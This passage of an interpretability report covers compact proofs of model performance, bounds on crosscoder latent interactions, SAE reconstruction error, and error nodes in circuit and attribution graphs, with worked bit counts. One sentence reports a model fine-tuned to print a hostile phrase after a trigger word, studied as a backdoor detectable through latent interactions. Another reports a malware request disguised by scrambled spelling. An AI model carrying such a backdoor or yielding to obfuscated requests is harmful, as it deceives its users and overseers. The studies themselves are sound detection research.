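Adding entries for larger combinations doesn't work either. The 65 latents active on one token in the running example form 2,080 pairs, 43,680 triples and about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations of all sizes. The whole dictionary has 2.6 trillion triples (own arithmetic). One can instead try to prove a limit on how much all the combinations together change the result, without listing them.

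### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain average score on a set of inputs. The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a lower bound on the score, and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. Because the argument is short compared with the weights, the researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound by the true score.

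Anyone can write such a proof without understanding the network, by running the network on every possible input. This brute-force proof gives the exact score but is extremely long. An empty proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Gross describes the range between these extremes in Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview. Checking half the inputs of a perfectly accurate network proves an accuracy of at least 50 per cent, so the bound grows in proportion to the proof's length when the proof uses no understanding of the network. A good explanation should give a higher bound for the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the method as a way to test any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it.

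Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head, no MLP and a width of 32, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The models all work in much the same way. The head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, and then copies what it attends to.

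| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic, without separating out the average | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

The names refer to how the proofs' length grows with the number of possible tokens, here 64. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on every such simplified version of a sequence, it is right on the full sequence. With the same number of operations, brute force could check only about four of the 16.8 million possible sequences (own arithmetic). The cubic proof's advantage grows with input length. To check a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof reaches a bound of 88.4 per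 cent in under two minutes.

The last two rows of the table show that better understanding can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. A short proof often bounds two quantities separately, using the worst case for each, even if the two worst cases cannot occur together. If the first quantity depends mostly on something that also affects the second, the proof can move the first quantity's average into the second term and bound only the small remainder separately. This raises the proved accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent at about the same proof length.

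Even so, a bound of 70 per cent is low for a model that is almost always right. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to what they call structureless noise. The matrix that determines attention from the tokens has one component about 620 times larger than the next, and they think that keeping only this component would slightly improve the model. But a proof has to show that the other components never change the answer, and the method that takes the least computation is to assume that all the small errors combine in the worst possible way. When they made this assumption and approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the bound became useless. The interference weights that Turner and colleagues measured raise a similar problem, because even if a weight never matters in practice, we would still have to show that it can't.

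These models have no MLP, so the proofs don't cover latents that interact at a neuron. Later proofs cover MLPs in networks that perform modular addition and other group operations, but researchers had to write each proof by hand.

### From a crosscoder to an error bound

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof. Crosscoders suit this because they describe every layer with the same latents. The derivation omits embeddings and the interaction between tokens, and defines the loss as the distance between the network's final activation and the correct output y.

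Let x_l be the true activation at layer l, x̂_l the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and T_l the function that the network computes between layers l − 1 and l. The loss then has an upper bound with two terms:

‖x_N − y‖ ≤ ‖x_N − x̂_N‖ + ‖x̂_N − y‖

where N is the last layer. The second term needs only the latents and the decoder. The first is the crosscoder's error at the last layer, which the proof bounds one layer at a time. If ε_l is the bound on the error at layer l, then

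ε_l = K_l ε_(l−1) + ‖T_l(x̂_(l−1)) − x̂_l‖

The constant K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the difference between two inputs. The first term therefore carries the old error forward, and the second adds the error that arises when the layer acts on the reconstruction. With an invented factor of 2 for every layer, the initial error could grow by a factor of up to 4,096 over twelve layers (own arithmetic).

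Computing the new error on every token would save little, so the next step replaces the layer with a sum of functions g_v, each of which depends on the activation f_v of a single latent:

‖T_l(x̂_(l−1)) − x̂_l‖ ≤ ‖T_l(x̂_(l−1)) − Σ g_v(f_v)‖ + ‖Σ g_v(f_v) − x̂_l‖

The sender can compute the last term in advance, one latent at a time, because each function takes only one number as input. The other term on the right is the error from interactions, which would be zero if the layer's output were exactly the sum of what the latents produce separately.

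To bound the interactions at an MLP layer, the paper picks the dominant latent at each neuron, which is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on that token, and ignores the others. A ReLU neuron's output never changes by more than its input does, so the ignored latents can change it by at most the sum of the sizes of their contributions. The interaction metric is the part of this error that comes from one ignored latent j at neuron k, where latent i is dominant:

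I_k(i, j) = (‖u_k‖ / M) × |f_j (w_k · d_j)|

Here w_k and u_k are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, d_j is the latent's decoder vector at the previous layer, and M measures the average size of the residual stream after the MLP. Dividing by M makes layers comparable.

The metric is an upper limit and can be positive when there is no interaction. Suppose a neuron has no bias and the dominant latent contributes 3. If another latent contributes −1, the neuron's output is 2, but the separate outputs are 3 and 0, which sum to 3, so the two latents interact. If the other latent contributes +1, the output is 4, which equals the sum of the separate outputs, so they don't interact. Apart from the scaling factor, the metric is 1 in both cases (own example). The dominant latent affects the metric only by being dominant, so a latent with large contributions everywhere will seem to interact with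 many others. This may explain why one latent, with a label about conflict-driven dialogue, appears in all nine of the strongest pairs in an ordinary crosscoder.

The paper also compares the metric with Shapley–Taylor indices, which separate the effect of a pair from the effects of its members by averaging over the possible orders of adding the latents. Removing latents according to either measure had similar effects on the model. The computation needed for the indices grows exponentially with the number of latents, while the computation for the metric grows linearly.

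### Training for one dominant latent

The procedure gives a tighter bound if one latent accounts for most of each neuron's input, so the paper trains crosscoders with a penalty on the average size of the other contributions, multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty resembles the interaction metric but leaves out the outgoing weights and the scaling.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, twice the width of the model's residual stream, and an average of 20 were active at a time. It reconstructed activations at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP blocks in the model's four layers. The running example's dictionary has the same width, 768, but about sixteen times as many latents.

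Without the penalty, the dominant latent accounted on average for 30 per cent of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. The penalty could raise this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but beyond that point the error began to rise. At λ = 2,000, the share was 92 per cent and the error was 25 per cent higher than without the penalty.

The researchers also removed latents from the neurons' inputs and measured the model's loss, because a large share doesn't prove that the dominant latent is responsible for the useful computation. Setting the MLP output to zero raises the loss, and they used "loss recovered" to mean the fraction of that increase that the reconstruction reverses. When they kept only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer, the unpenalised crosscoder retained 10 per cent of the loss recovered by its own full reconstruction,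 and the crosscoder with λ = 200 retained 63 per cent of its own. A stronger penalty concentrates the computation further but damages the reconstruction. At λ = 1,000, with all latents in place, the second layer recovered about half as much of the loss as it did without the penalty.

When each neuron keeps only its dominant latent, different neurons can keep different latents on the same token, and these choices change from token to token. In the running example, with 65 active latents and 3,072 neurons, sending the choice for every neuron would take about 18,500 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the active latents (own arithmetic). A receiver who has the decoder and the neurons' incoming weights can work out the choices instead, but then the message has to include original weights that the explanation was supposed to replace.

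The penalty had little effect on how easy the latents were to label. A language model used to judge whether a label fitted a token correctly classified 88 per cent of the active examples and 92 per cent of the inactive ones, compared with 90 and 91 per cent without the penalty. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looked similar on Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

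On a network trained for modular addition, however, the error rose steeply once the dominant share passed 60 per cent. Each neuron in that network combines a sine and a cosine component, and the computation requires both. The penalty can therefore remove interactions that come from the choice of latents, but not those that the computation requires. No one knows how much of a large language model's computation requires such interactions. The TinyStories results may be too favourable, because the neurons in that model are easier to interpret than those in larger models.

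Some interactions also carry useful information. The researchers used the metric to sort the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters. Given the labels of several latents from a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. They also tested a model fine-tuned to print a hostile phrase after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the tokens in the phrase had unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. If these clusters and anomalies reflect real mechanisms, a shorter explanation that dropped all interactions would omit those mechanisms.

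### How far the bounds reach

The procedure does not yet produce a useful proof for a whole model because, according to the paper, the errors are so large that the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing about performance. The bounds within a single MLP layer are not vacuous. The explicit metric covers only MLPs, and a full proof would also need to bound the interactions in attention and normalisation. For attention, the researchers expanded the query-key scores into pairs of latents. In the example they show, one pair was much stronger than the others, so a short list of pairs may be enough for attention.

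Reconstruction error is another obstacle. With all latents in place, the crosscoders' average loss recovered fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Proving that the dominant latents match the full crosscoder in the last layer would therefore establish little about the original model, because the crosscoder already misses most of what the MLP contributes.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove error bounds for existing SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2, one layer at a time. For a given sentence, they form a continuous region of activations that covers versions of the sentence with synonyms. A verification program then bounds how far any coordinate of the sparse dictionary's output can be from its target anywhere in that region. The bounds are looser in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there,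 so the looser bounds don't come only from the program. Further training with the bound in the loss reduced it by about 90 per cent for an SAE at layer 6. But the program can't yet follow a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new one at each layer. As with the crosscoder, the hard part is combining guarantees across layers.

### Proof length as a measure of explanation

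In the interview with Filan, Gross says that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input, rather than the network itself. A dictionary can therefore be much larger than the network and still shorten the proof, if it leaves less work to do on each input. If a crosscoder had as many latents as the running example, with 65 active, decoding the active latents into one layer's activations would take about 50,000 multiplications, compared with 4.7 million for the MLP layer itself (own arithmetic). By this measure, a dictionary with eight times as many weights as the layer could still be a good explanation.

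The saving assumes that the proof already lists the active latents for the whole dataset. Checking the proof then means confirming that these latents decode to nearly the right inputs, without running the encoder. Gross counts only the work of checking the proof, not that of finding it or training the crosscoder. Several parts of an explanation therefore count differently toward proof length than toward description length in bits (the figures are this report's own arithmetic, based on the running example).

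| Part of the explanation | Description length in bits | Proof length |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 154 million bits, if the receiver has to handle new inputs | No operations, if the proof lists the latents |
| Virtual weights between two dictionaries | No extra bits once the vectors are known | 480 billion multiplications to compute them all |
| Small accidental interactions | No extra bits | Operations to bound them, or a looser bound |
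| Verbal labels | 8 million bits at 20 tokens each | No operations |
| Original weights | Not part of the message, if the explanation replaces them | Part of the program's input |

Counting operations accounts for the work needed to use a message, which counting bits ignores. Even a short message can take an enormous amount of work to use, as with two sets of vectors that determine 625 million virtual weights. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which proposes to judge explanations by minimum description length, acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computation and so describe human readers poorly. Proof length counts computation, but it counts a computer's operations, so a proof with two million operations is considered short even though nobody could follow it by hand. A reader also can't learn what any latent represents from a proof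 without labels.

The choice of which interactions to check also affects the length directly. Gross estimates that checking pairs takes about as many runs of the network as the square of the number of latents, which is 625 million runs for the hypothetical crosscoder on GPT-2 small. On each token, the proof can skip the twelve layers, which take about 85 million multiplications, but in its simplest form it still computes the scores for all 50,257 possible next tokens, which takes another 39 million. The proof would then be shorter than brute force only for datasets of more than about 910 million tokens, or about 23 trillion if it had to check triples in the same way (own arithmetic, leaving out the attention scores). Gross plans to start with pairs and add larger groups only where the measured interactions require them.

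A proof's length is meaningful only together with its bound, just as a description's length in bits is meaningful only together with its accuracy. Across all the proofs that Gross and colleagues compared, those using more understanding of the model were shorter but gave looser bounds. Among proofs that relied on the same approximation, the bound was tighter for models where the approximation was more accurate. The evidence that compact proofs measure understanding comes from these comparisons on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues call the findings preliminary. A loose bound could mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a short proof that the noise is harmless.

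Gross is interested in relaxing the worst-case requirement. A program could sample the small terms and give a bound that holds with high probability, or prove what it can about the structured parts of the network and estimate the rest statistically. This might keep harmless noise from distorting the measure, but it could miss the rare inputs on which several latents interact strongly, which a worst-case proof has to cover.

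## Reconstruction error and error nodes in circuits

The SAE in the running example leaves 7 per cent of the variance of GPT-2's activations unexplained, so its 1,405 bits per token describe only the other 93 per cent. A receiver who needs the exact activations also needs the error vector x − x̂, which has 768 entries, as the activation does. At 8 bits per entry, the error vector takes 6,144 bits per token, more than four times as many as the latents (own arithmetic).

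Few purposes require the error at full precision, so a better code can approximate it in fewer bits. By the Gaussian formula used earlier for the direct code, cutting the unexplained variance from 7 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes ½ log₂(0.07/0.001), or 3.06 bits per entry. This is about 2,350 bits per token, still well above the 1,405 for the latents. Each further halving of the unexplained variance adds 384 bits per token. The bit counts are this report's own calculations.

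| Unexplained variance allowed | Bits for latents | Bits for error | Total | Direct code without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 1,405 | 0 | 1,405 | 1,470 |
| 1 per cent | 1,405 | 1,080 | 2,480 | 2,550 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,405 | 2,350 | 3,760 | 3,830 |

The SAE's message is about 70 bits shorter than the direct code in every row, because below 7 per cent both codes use the same number of extra bits for each further gain in accuracy. As the message gets longer, the saving shrinks from 5 per cent of it to 2 per cent. The Gaussian figures are again upper limits. If the error were spread as unevenly as the activations in the earlier invented example, the 2,350 bits would fall to about 1,890 (own arithmetic).

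When the explanation describes the MLP layer itself, the sender can't list the errors, because they depend on inputs that nobody has chosen yet. The receiver could compute them only by running the original layer. An exact explanation would then need the transcoder's 307 million bits plus the layer's 37.7 million, even though the layer alone would be enough.

### What the error consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tried to separate SAE errors that might disappear with a larger dictionary from those that would remain. They studied 329 published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector from the original activation, then tested it on 97,000 others.

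The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They take the result as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces of the activations. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, here by about 10 per cent. If the map were only correcting for that, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.5.

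The clearest results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for which there are SAEs with about 60 active latents and dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained, where W is the number of latents:

SAE alone: 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

SAE plus predicted error: 0.122

The second line is constant because the nonlinear error hardly changed with dictionary size. Any improvement from a larger dictionary must therefore come from reducing the linear error. This splits the linear error into a part that shrinks as W grows, which they attribute to absent latents, and a part that remains. The table gives the curves' values at three dictionary sizes and in the limit, calculated for this report as percentages of the variance.

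| Latents | Absent latents | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 131,072 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 18.6 |

The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions. Replacing the smallest of these dictionaries with the largest would shorten the description of the error by about 900 bits per token, but identifying 60 latents in the longer list would take 360 more bits. The decoder would also grow by about 30 billion bits, so the larger dictionary would make the total description shorter only after about 55 million tokens. Even with a million latents, reducing the error to 0.1 per cent would take about 13,900 bits per token, nearly nine times as many as the latents themselves (own arithmetic, at 7 bits per activation).

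The floor of 18.6 per cent is extrapolated from one layer at one sparsity. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although fewer SAEs were available there. GPT-2's 7 per cent is already far below Gemma's floor, so the numbers don't apply to the running example. But each enlargement of the dictionary may still remove less error than the last, as in Gemma.

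Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error and is mostly not a sum of concepts that the SAE has yet to learn. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, a linear function of the activation should predict its squared length. This works almost perfectly for the activations and notably less well for the nonlinear error. They also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and a language model's labels for its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These fairly small differences support the claim that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing latents, but the SAE trained on it still explained 41 per cent of its variance.

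When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that error's size. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so some passages remain hard to describe whichever dictionary the sender uses.

### Attempts to reduce the error

An SAE's encoder selects its latents in a single step and may not find the best set. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a search that adds one latent at a time and readjusts the strengths. They kept the same decoder and the same number of active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, with its fitted floor falling from 12.2 to 11.7 per cent. A better encoder therefore seems to remove mainly linear errors.

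They also tried to predict the error from the SAEs of earlier components, whose outputs add up to the residual stream. The receiver of a full explanation already has those latents, so predicting the error this way would add no bits per token. These predictions accounted for 6 to 10 per cent of the total error at layer 20. In the running example, predicting 10 per cent of the error would save about 58 of the 2,350 bits (own arithmetic).

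Activating more latents reduces the nonlinear error, but each active latent takes 21.6 bits in the running example. An additional latent therefore shortens an exact message only if it removes at least 3.8 per cent of the remaining error. The first 65 latents removed about 4.0 per cent each on average (own arithmetic). An encoder usually finds the most useful latents first, so the 66th would probably remove less than 3.8 per cent.

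Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense side channel to SAEs, made up of a few always-active directions that could carry the linear error. With 20 directions at 8 bits each, the channel would take 160 bits per token (this report's own arithmetic, using an invented number of directions). It would shorten an exact message if it removed at least a quarter of the error, but nobody could read it as a list of concepts.

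### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Researchers who explain a behaviour with a circuit have to decide what to do with the SAEs' reconstruction error. If they drop it, every later layer receives a slightly wrong input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) keep it in the circuit. They trained SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as the sum of its active latents, a bias and an error term. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Each latent at each token is a node in the circuit, and so is each error term.

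Marks and colleagues find the nodes that matter by comparing pairs of prompts. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". A node's indirect effect is how much the preference for "are" rises on the first prompt when the node takes the value it has on the second. Measuring this for each node separately would take far too many runs of the model, so they estimate it from gradients. They keep the nodes and edges whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

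They measure success by faithfulness:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average preference for the right verb, m(C) is the preference when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and m(∅) is the preference when all nodes are fixed. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to account for half.

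Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because an error node is an entire vector. In Pythia-70M, an error vector has 512 entries, so it takes 4,096 bits at 8 bits per entry. A latent from one of their dictionaries takes 15 bits to identify and, as in the running example, 7 bits for its strength. One error node can therefore hold as many bits as 186 latents (own arithmetic).

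Marks and colleagues tested how much the model's performance depended on the error nodes by removing them. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced performance, and adding more latents could not restore it. Removing only the error nodes of the MLPs and attention blocks did less harm. This makes sense because later layers read everything from the residual stream, while an MLP's output is only one of many contributions to it. The latents were also necessary, since ablating just a few nodes of a circuit eliminated the performance even when all the errors were kept.

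A circuit small enough to read explains much less. Marks and colleagues analysed by hand an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with a noun before the relative clause. Some of the circuit's latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause ends, and others promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness is 0.21.

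### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs also contain error nodes, but they use transcoders instead of SAEs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* built such graphs for GPT-2 small in 2024 and used them to study how the model handles brackets, repeated sequences and indirect objects. The best-known version is by Ameisen and colleagues. One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

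The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder for the whole model. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token. It leaves about 11.5 per cent of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents, 235 of them active on an average token, left 21.7 per cent unexplained.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Errors accumulate because each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it. The replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The set excludes easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match on ordinary text may well be higher.

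To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error to the replacement model at every token and layer, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the original's output on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the latents' activation functions.

The graph has a node for every active latent, every token of the prompt, every error vector and each likely next token. For a ten-token prompt, the 18-layer model would have about 880 latent nodes and 170 error nodes (own arithmetic, from the averages above). An edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

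A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st adds up all the linear paths from s to t, both directly through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent sum to its input before the activation function. Suppose a latent receives 2 from another latent, 1 from a token, −0.5 from a third latent and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is then 3. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph never traces where an error came from.

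Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and scales the inputs of every node to sum to one. In the example, the inputs without signs add up to 4, so the error node supplies an eighth. If A is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

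where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes that together have about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

In the acronym graph, one path starts at each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word promote latents for its first letter, which promote "say DAG" latents and the output. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the latents for one word, the latents for its first letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

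### How much of the graph is error

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores before pruning were as follows.

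| Dictionary, 10 million latents in total | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of dictionary have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length can explain this. If errors supply 20 per cent of the input at each step, a path of n steps keeps 0.8ⁿ of its influence, so the cross-layer transcoder's score of 0.61 corresponds to 2.2 steps. For the separate transcoders, 0.78ⁿ reaches 0.37 after 4.0 steps (own arithmetic). These estimates are close to the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 that Ameisen and colleagues measured on a different prompt. The cross-layer transcoder seems to do better mainly because its paths have fewer steps at which errors can enter. Its latents shorten the paths by writing to many layers at once, although the original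 model may compute in several steps what the graph shows as one.

Pruning lowers the scores further because deleted nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give the results for another acronym prompt at four settings.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 makes the graph much easier to read and reduces completeness by 0.17.

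The scores describe the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a latent's predicted influence on another and the measured effect was 0.72. When they perturbed both models' activations in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged considerably over further layers. The local replacement model holds the errors constant, whereas in the original, changing one latent can also change the part of the activation that the dictionary misses.

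Freezing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the mechanism, and neither score reflects the omission. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between latents, though this makes the graph longer.

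Other groups can now measure such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes the direct effects of latents, error nodes and tokens in open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

### Whether error nodes explain anything

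An error node contains whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, but doesn't explain it. A local replacement model built from a dictionary with no latents would still reproduce the original model's output exactly, because every MLP output would be an error node. The exact match is therefore not evidence for the explanation, since the error nodes guarantee it.

In some graphs, error nodes obscure the entire mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. They suspect that the transcoder performed poorly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. If so, attribution graphs will tend to be least informative about unusual inputs.

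The argument for including error nodes is that they make the reconstruction error explicit in the circuit. Without them, a circuit would either fail to reproduce the model's behaviour or attribute effects to the latents that they don't produce. With them, one can measure how much of the output the latents account for and use this to compare dictionaries. Marks and colleagues observed that circuits from better SAEs attributed less of the total effect to error nodes.

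A circuit can be useful even if researchers don't understand its reconstruction errors. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found a circuit with 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. The classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent.

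The defence is convincing as long as the explanation's length includes the error nodes. Error nodes and latents each appear as one small symbol in a drawing of the graph, but a latent's symbol refers to a dictionary entry that the receiver already has. An error node has no such entry, so the sender must either transmit its vector or admit that the explanation stops there.

Using neurons as nodes would avoid reconstruction error, because a list of all neuron activations reproduces an MLP's output exactly. But neuron circuits have needed many more nodes, as in the agreement experiment. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures, although to make the comparison they had to discard weak neuron activations, which reintroduces error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. If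 neuron circuits can be about as small as circuits of latents, the shortest exact explanation of a behaviour may not need a dictionary.

### The bits in one graph

We can roughly estimate the description length of a pruned graph for GPT-2 small by assuming 25,000 latents in each of the twelve layers, or 300,000 in all, and a ten-token prompt. Each node then takes 18.2 bits to identify its latent, 3.3 to identify its token and 7 to record its strength. The table treats all nodes as latents and allows 8 bits per edge and 20 tokens per label. The first graph has 55 nodes, as in the default setting above, and every possible edge between them. The second has 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, within the range that Ameisen and colleagues describe as common. All figures are our own arithmetic.

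| Part | 55 nodes, 1,485 edges | 300 nodes, 20,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,600 bits | 8,600 bits |
| Edges | 11,900 bits | 204,000 bits |
| Labels | 17,200 bits | 94,000 bits |
| Total | about 31,000 bits | about 307,000 bits |

These totals leave out the contents of the error nodes. Each error vector takes 6,144 bits, so five would take as many bits as the whole smaller graph. A complete set for ten tokens and twelve layers would take 737,000 bits, or 282,000 with the efficient code. Checking the edges would also require the frozen attention patterns, which take another 63,000 bits for the model's 144 heads (own arithmetic).

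A 31,000-bit graph is much shorter than GPT-2's weights, which take a billion bits, but it explains only one token of output, which takes about 16 bits to state. About 32,000 graphs of this size, or 3,200 of the larger size, would take as many bits as the weights (own arithmetic). Those graphs would cover a tiny number of prompts for a language model, and the receiver could infer nothing definite from them about the next prompt.

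### Parts that recur across prompts

If graphs share parts, describing them together can take far fewer bits than describing each one separately, because the sender can describe each shared part once and refer to it afterwards. Labels are the easiest part to share. Sending labels for all 300,000 latents takes 94 million bits, after which each of the smaller graphs needs only 13,000 bits instead of 31,000 (own arithmetic).

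The edges are harder to share because an edge's weight depends on its source's activation and on the prompt's attention patterns. Only the direct part, the virtual weight, is the same everywhere.

Arithmetic is a favourable case. For the 10,000 sums discussed earlier, separate graphs of the smaller size would take 306 million bits. A single table of the virtual weights among the 18-layer model's 2,931 addition latents, with labels and a list of 55 active latents for each sum, would take about 47 million bits. However, the table leaves out the connections through attention. A list of the 10,000 answers would take only 80,000 bits (own arithmetic), so the table is worth its length only to someone who wants to know how the model adds.

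There is some evidence that circuits for language also share parts. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for agreement across a relative clause overlapped significantly with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase (as in "The secretaries near the cars"), and less with the circuits for simpler sentences. They also produced circuits for thousands of behaviours automatically, by first grouping similar contexts. In one group, where the model continues a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, the circuit combined general latents for succession with several narrow ones that copy particular patterns.

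Other evidence suggests that latents recur less than one would hope. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Individual latents were active on fewer of the prompts as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the error but splits the recurring parts into more pieces. The sender saves bits on each graph's error nodes but may lose those savings because the graphs have less in common.

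To compensate, Ameisen and colleagues group latents with similar roles into "supernodes". Recording a fixed grouping would take few bits. Assigning each of 300,000 latents to one of 10,000 groups, for example, takes about 4 million bits (own arithmetic, with a hypothetical number of groups). But the right grouping depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, three latents for "digital" in different contexts belong together because the word begins with D. The first letter would be irrelevant in a sentence about digital cameras. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so they did it by hand for each graph.

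## The whole cost compared with the original weights

A sender can describe the MLP layer of the running example in two ways. The first message contains the hypothetical transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors and a label for each latent. The second keeps the labels but replaces the vectors with ten connections per latent. Neither message specifies which latents are active on particular tokens. The figures below are in millions of bits (own arithmetic).

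| Part | With vectors | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 307.2 | 0 |
| Labels, 20 tokens each | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Connections, ten per latent | 0 (the receiver computes them) | 5.7 |
| Total | 315.0 | 13.5 |
| Total relative to the layer's 37.7 | 8.3 times | 0.36 times |
| Total with the original layer added | 352.8 | 51.2 |

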